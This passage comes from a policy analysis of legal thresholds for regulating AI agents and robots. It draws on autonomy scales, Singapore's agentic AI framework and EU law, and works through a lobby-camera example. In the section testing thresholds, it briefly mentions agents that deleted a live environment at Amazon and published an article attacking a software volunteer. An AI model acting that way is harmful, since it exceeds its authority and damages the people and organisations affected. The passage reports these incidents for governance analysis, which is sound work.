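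Their efficacy scale runs from 0 to 5, and an agent's score depends on how much it can change and where it works. An agent with limited powers scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it affects the world only through people, and 3 if it can act on physical objects directly. An agent with comprehensive control in the physical world scores 5. The same model can therefore score differently depending on its tools and setting. They see a large difference between software that recommends trades to an investor and software that carries out trades worth millions of dollars.

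The efficacy scale has two weaknesses as a legal test. It gives a 0 to any system that only observes, so a camera that identifies everyone in a crowd gets the same score as a rain gauge, although EU law treats the camera as high-risk. An agent that transfers money by itself is also hard to place, because it works outside a simulation, needs no human intermediary and touches no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scale as initial guidance that needs refinement. A profile made up of several scores also leaves lawmakers to decide which combination should trigger a duty.

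### Singapore's framework

Singapore turned some of these ideas into official guidance in January 2026, when its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for AI agents. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). The revised version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), reflects comments from more than 60 companies.

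Like Feng and his co-authors, IMDA separates what an agent can do from how freely it decides. An organisation should check whether the agent works only in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), in the organisation's own systems or in outside services. It should also check whether the agent can only read information or can change it, and whether those changes are reversible. An agent that operates an ordinary computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard needs particular care, because it can do almost anything a person could do on it.

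IMDA considers it impractical for people to watch every step an agent takes, so it recommends human approval at important points, such as before the agent deletes a database or makes a payment above a set amount. It also suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond, which is a good way to find reviewers who approve everything without reading it. The framework's main weakness is that the organisation that wants to use the agent also assesses it, and nobody has to check the result.

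*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), which studies agents for public services and other regulated work, gives a more detailed scale for changes to records. It distinguishes changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft note on a case file, from those that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a completed official filing. Approval does not alter this distinction, since a payment is just as hard to recover if an official authorised it.

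Safin and Balta also argue that an agent with more autonomy should have less power. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries for staff could work unsupervised, because it cannot alter any official record. An agent that updates those records should act only when an official tells it to.

### Six possible thresholds

These proposals and the laws compared earlier suggest six places where new obligations could begin:

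1. **Movement.** The system can use its own power to move itself or another object, including a lock or valve.
2. **Power over records, money or access.** The system can alter a record that people rely on, transfer money, or grant or refuse entry to a place, an account or a service.
3. **Severe or irreversible harm.** A plausible failure, including a missed detection or a false alarm, could kill or seriously injure someone, or cause a serious loss that nobody can fully reverse.
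4. **No chance to stop it.** Once the system acts, nobody has the information, authority and time to stop the effect before it happens.
5. **Open-ended actions.** Nobody can list in advance everything the system can do, for example because it writes its own code or combines general-purpose tools.
6. **Identification by sensing.** The system can work out who a particular person is from sensor data, even if it does nothing else.

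### One camera, five upgrades

Suppose a private company puts a wireless security camera in its office lobby, which visitors can enter freely. At first the camera only records. Then the company sets it to recognise people crossing the lobby and alert a guard when one of them is on a list of banned visitors. Next the company connects the camera to the doors, so that the camera locks them automatically when it recognises a banned visitor. Later the company mounts the camera on a wheeled robot that patrols a fixed route. Finally, it adds an AI agent that plans the robot's tasks from general instructions such as "reduce theft".

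The table shows the main EU duties that change each time, including rules that have passed but do not yet apply.

| Upgrade | EU duties that change | Thresholds crossed for the first time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records | Data protection duties begin, including a lawful basis, notices and limited storage. Radio equipment rules apply, and product cybersecurity rules follow in December 2027. | None |
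| Recognises people and alerts a guard | The company needs an exception to the ban on biometric identification. From December 2027 the system is high-risk under the AI Act, and two people must confirm each match before anyone acts on it. | Identification by sensing |
| Locks doors itself | Rules on automated decisions apply if the lock-out seriously affects someone. The manufacturer may have to reassess cybersecurity if it did not foresee door control. The two-person rule prevents the camera from locking a door on its own match. | Movement; power over access; no chance to stop it; severe harm, if people could be trapped inside |
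| Patrols on wheels | From January 2027, machinery duties apply, including a risk assessment, a technical file and protection against collisions. | Severe harm, if the robot could seriously injure someone and the locks had not already crossed this threshold |
| Plans its own tasks | No new duty begins just because the system uses an agent. The manufacturer may need a new assessment if it did not foresee the change, and extra machinery duties apply if the robot's behaviour evolves. | Open-ended actions |

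The recording camera crosses none of the six thresholds, but data protection law already imposes many duties on its use. New thresholds for acting would therefore add to the rules on collecting personal data and could not replace them.

If the company added the lock, the two-person rule would make it unlawful to use on banned visitors. If visitors instead had to step up to a face scanner at the entrance, the rule would probably not apply, because the Commission's draft guidelines do not treat such scanners as high-risk. Moving the camera from the ceiling to the entrance could therefore change the company's duties more than connecting it to the lock.

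Adding wheels creates the most new product safety duties, although a locked exit could be more dangerous in a fire than a slow robot. National fire safety rules partly make up for this mismatch, since they commonly require that people be able to leave a building.

EU law is least clear about adding the agent, which expands what the robot can do more than any earlier upgrade. An agent told to reduce theft might follow a cleaner around the building, study when employees come and go, or ask a manager to discipline someone. The AI Act treats software that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk only if that is part of its intended purpose. The camera in this example is already high-risk because it recognises faces. A patrol robot with the same agent but no face recognition could start watching particular workers without being classified as high-risk.

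### Harmless systems caught and dangerous ones missed

A threshold that works for the camera may work badly for other systems. We can test it on an ordinary home thermostat, a credit score, and a coding agent that can change a company's live computer systems.

| Threshold | Home thermostat | Credit score | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movement | Yes | No | No |
| Power over records, money or access | No | Only if the software also refuses the loan | Yes |
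| Severe or irreversible harm | Not in most homes | Arguable | Yes |
| No chance to stop it | Yes | Only if the software also refuses the loan | Often |
| Open-ended actions | No | No | Yes |
| Identification by sensing | No | No | No |

Movement is the easiest threshold to check, because an inspector can look for a motor, but it is a poor guide to danger. It would cover thermostats that open a valve, automatic doors and toy cars, but not the coding agent that deleted a live environment at Amazon.

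An energy limit like the one in EU drone law would exclude many harmless machines. A moving object's energy is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed. A 5-kilogram robot vacuum cleaner moving at 0.3 metres a second has about 0.2 joules, while a 100-kilogram patrol robot moving at 1.5 metres a second has about 113 joules. But the limit would also exclude an insulin pump, which needs very little energy to deliver a fatal dose.

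A threshold based on changes to records, money or access covers the coding agent, but it also covers a library system that renews a loan and a calendar assistant that moves a meeting. Limiting the duty to changes that are hard to undo, as Safin and Balta's scale would allow, would exclude most such cases. The threshold still does not cover the agent that published an article attacking a software volunteer, because that agent transferred no money, refused no access and altered no existing record. Lawmakers could add publishing to the list, but they would then have to exempt the many programs that post weather reports and train times.

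A threshold based on severe or irreversible harm comes closest to matching lawmakers' concerns. It covers sensing systems such as a glucose monitor that gives false readings, and it excludes a thermostat unless someone frail depends on the heating.

The threshold for severe harm misses small harms that add up. If a bank's fraud filter checked ten million payments a day and wrongly blocked one in a thousand, it would stop 10,000 legitimate payments daily, but few of those errors would count as severe. The threshold also relies on predicting which failures are plausible, and a developer who had tested agents in isolation before July 2026 might not have listed an attack on an outside company.

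A threshold based on whether people have no chance to stop a system's effect covers a thermostat that turns on the heating while everyone is asleep. It also covers automatic emergency braking, which prevents crashes because it does not wait for the driver. Crossing the threshold is therefore a poor reason to ban a system, but a good reason to ask for stronger evidence that it works. The threshold does not cover dangerous machines that people control, such as a remotely driven armed robot, or systems whose reviewers have time to intervene but rarely do.

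Of the three test systems, only the coding agent has an open-ended range of actions. A threshold based on that range would cover the agent even on a sealed computer where it could damage nothing important, but it would not apply to a spring gun, which can do only one thing. The threshold is useful for identifying when a list of tests cannot cover everything a system might do. A regulator could then require monitoring while the agent works and limits on its tools.

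An identification threshold would cover none of the three, and it would cover a photo album that recognises the owner's relatives. But it is the only threshold that applies when the lobby camera starts to recognise people. Limiting the rule to places open to the public would exclude the photo album, but it would also exclude an employer that identifies staff in a private office.

The credit score does not clearly cross any of the six thresholds if a lender's employee makes the final decision. EU law covers it anyway, because lenders rely on scores for decisions that can seriously affect people. The six thresholds concern only acting, causing harm and identifying people, so lawmakers would also need one for information that organisations routinely follow when making important decisions about individuals.

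### Sharp lines and gradual duties

A sharp category gives the manufacturer certainty. If a law required an outside check for every camera that can lock a door, the manufacturer would know that its camera needed one before spending money on the design. Under a scale like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, it would have to judge whether the camera has a minor or an intermediate impact, and an authority might disagree after the product was on sale.

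The cost of a sharp line falls on products just above it. Suppose the outside check costs €100,000 and adding a lock would increase the manufacturer's profit by €80,000 before paying for the check. The manufacturer will leave the lock out, even if it is safe. If a first round of checks cost €20,000, and only locks that could trap people needed the remaining checks, the safe lock would add €60,000 in profit and the manufacturer would probably sell it. But someone has to write the rules for each round and decide which products need the next one, and small companies may find a single rule cheaper to follow.

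Companies will also design products to stay below any legal threshold that costs money to cross. Lawmakers sometimes want this, because the cheapest way to avoid a duty can also make the product safer. For example, if extra duties begin when a coding agent can change live systems, a developer can avoid them by giving the agent read-only access. If duties begin when a lock could trap people, the manufacturer can add a handle on the inside.

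Companies can avoid the duty under other thresholds while changing very little about the system. If duties begin when nobody approves an action, the camera's manufacturer can add an approval button for the guard, who may press it every time without looking. A company could also split one agent into two, one that only reads information and one that only carries out instructions. A threshold based on the power to change records would be hard to avoid this way, because the second agent would still have that power. A threshold based on an open-ended range of actions might be easier to avoid, because the company could say that the second agent accepts only a short list of commands.

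Gradual duties reduce the reward for staying just below a threshold but do not remove it, because each step on a five-level scale is itself a threshold. A developer that faces much stricter controls at level 4 has a reason to call its agent level 3 and have it ask the user a few unimportant questions.

### Who measures the ability

An inspector can find a motor or check whether a program has permission to make payments, but it is harder to establish how much an agent can do without help. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the required success rate, it is at level 5. Otherwise, the testers give it approvals, then advice, then more direct help, until it succeeds. An agent that needs constant direction would have to repeat the tasks five times, although testers could save money by starting at the level they expect.

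The test has a weakness as a safety measure. An agent that keeps making mistakes without help will receive a low autonomy level, but its owner could still let it run unattended, and it might then be more dangerous than a reliable agent at level 5. A regulator would therefore need to know how the owner uses the agent as well as how much help it needs to succeed.

Under the proposal for certificates, the developer would submit a working agent with evidence that it stays at or below the claimed level of autonomy, and an outside body would run private tests. This body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. Private certifiers could expand quickly if demand grew, but those that depend on developers for income may hesitate to fail their agents. A public body avoids this conflict but may not have enough staff to retest agents whenever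 they gain new tools.

Testing every agent independently would be expensive and would often cover systems that can do little damage. A cheaper rule would require providers to analyse possible failures when a system has a feature that anyone can verify, such as a motor, face recognition or permission to transfer money. An outside body could then check the analysis if the provider finds a risk of severe or irreversible harm, and check a random sample of the others to discourage providers from understating the danger. The lobby camera would need a failure analysis when it starts to recognise people and another when it gains control of the doors. Unless an analysis was sampled at random, it would be checked only if a failure could cause such harm, for example by trapping people in a fire.
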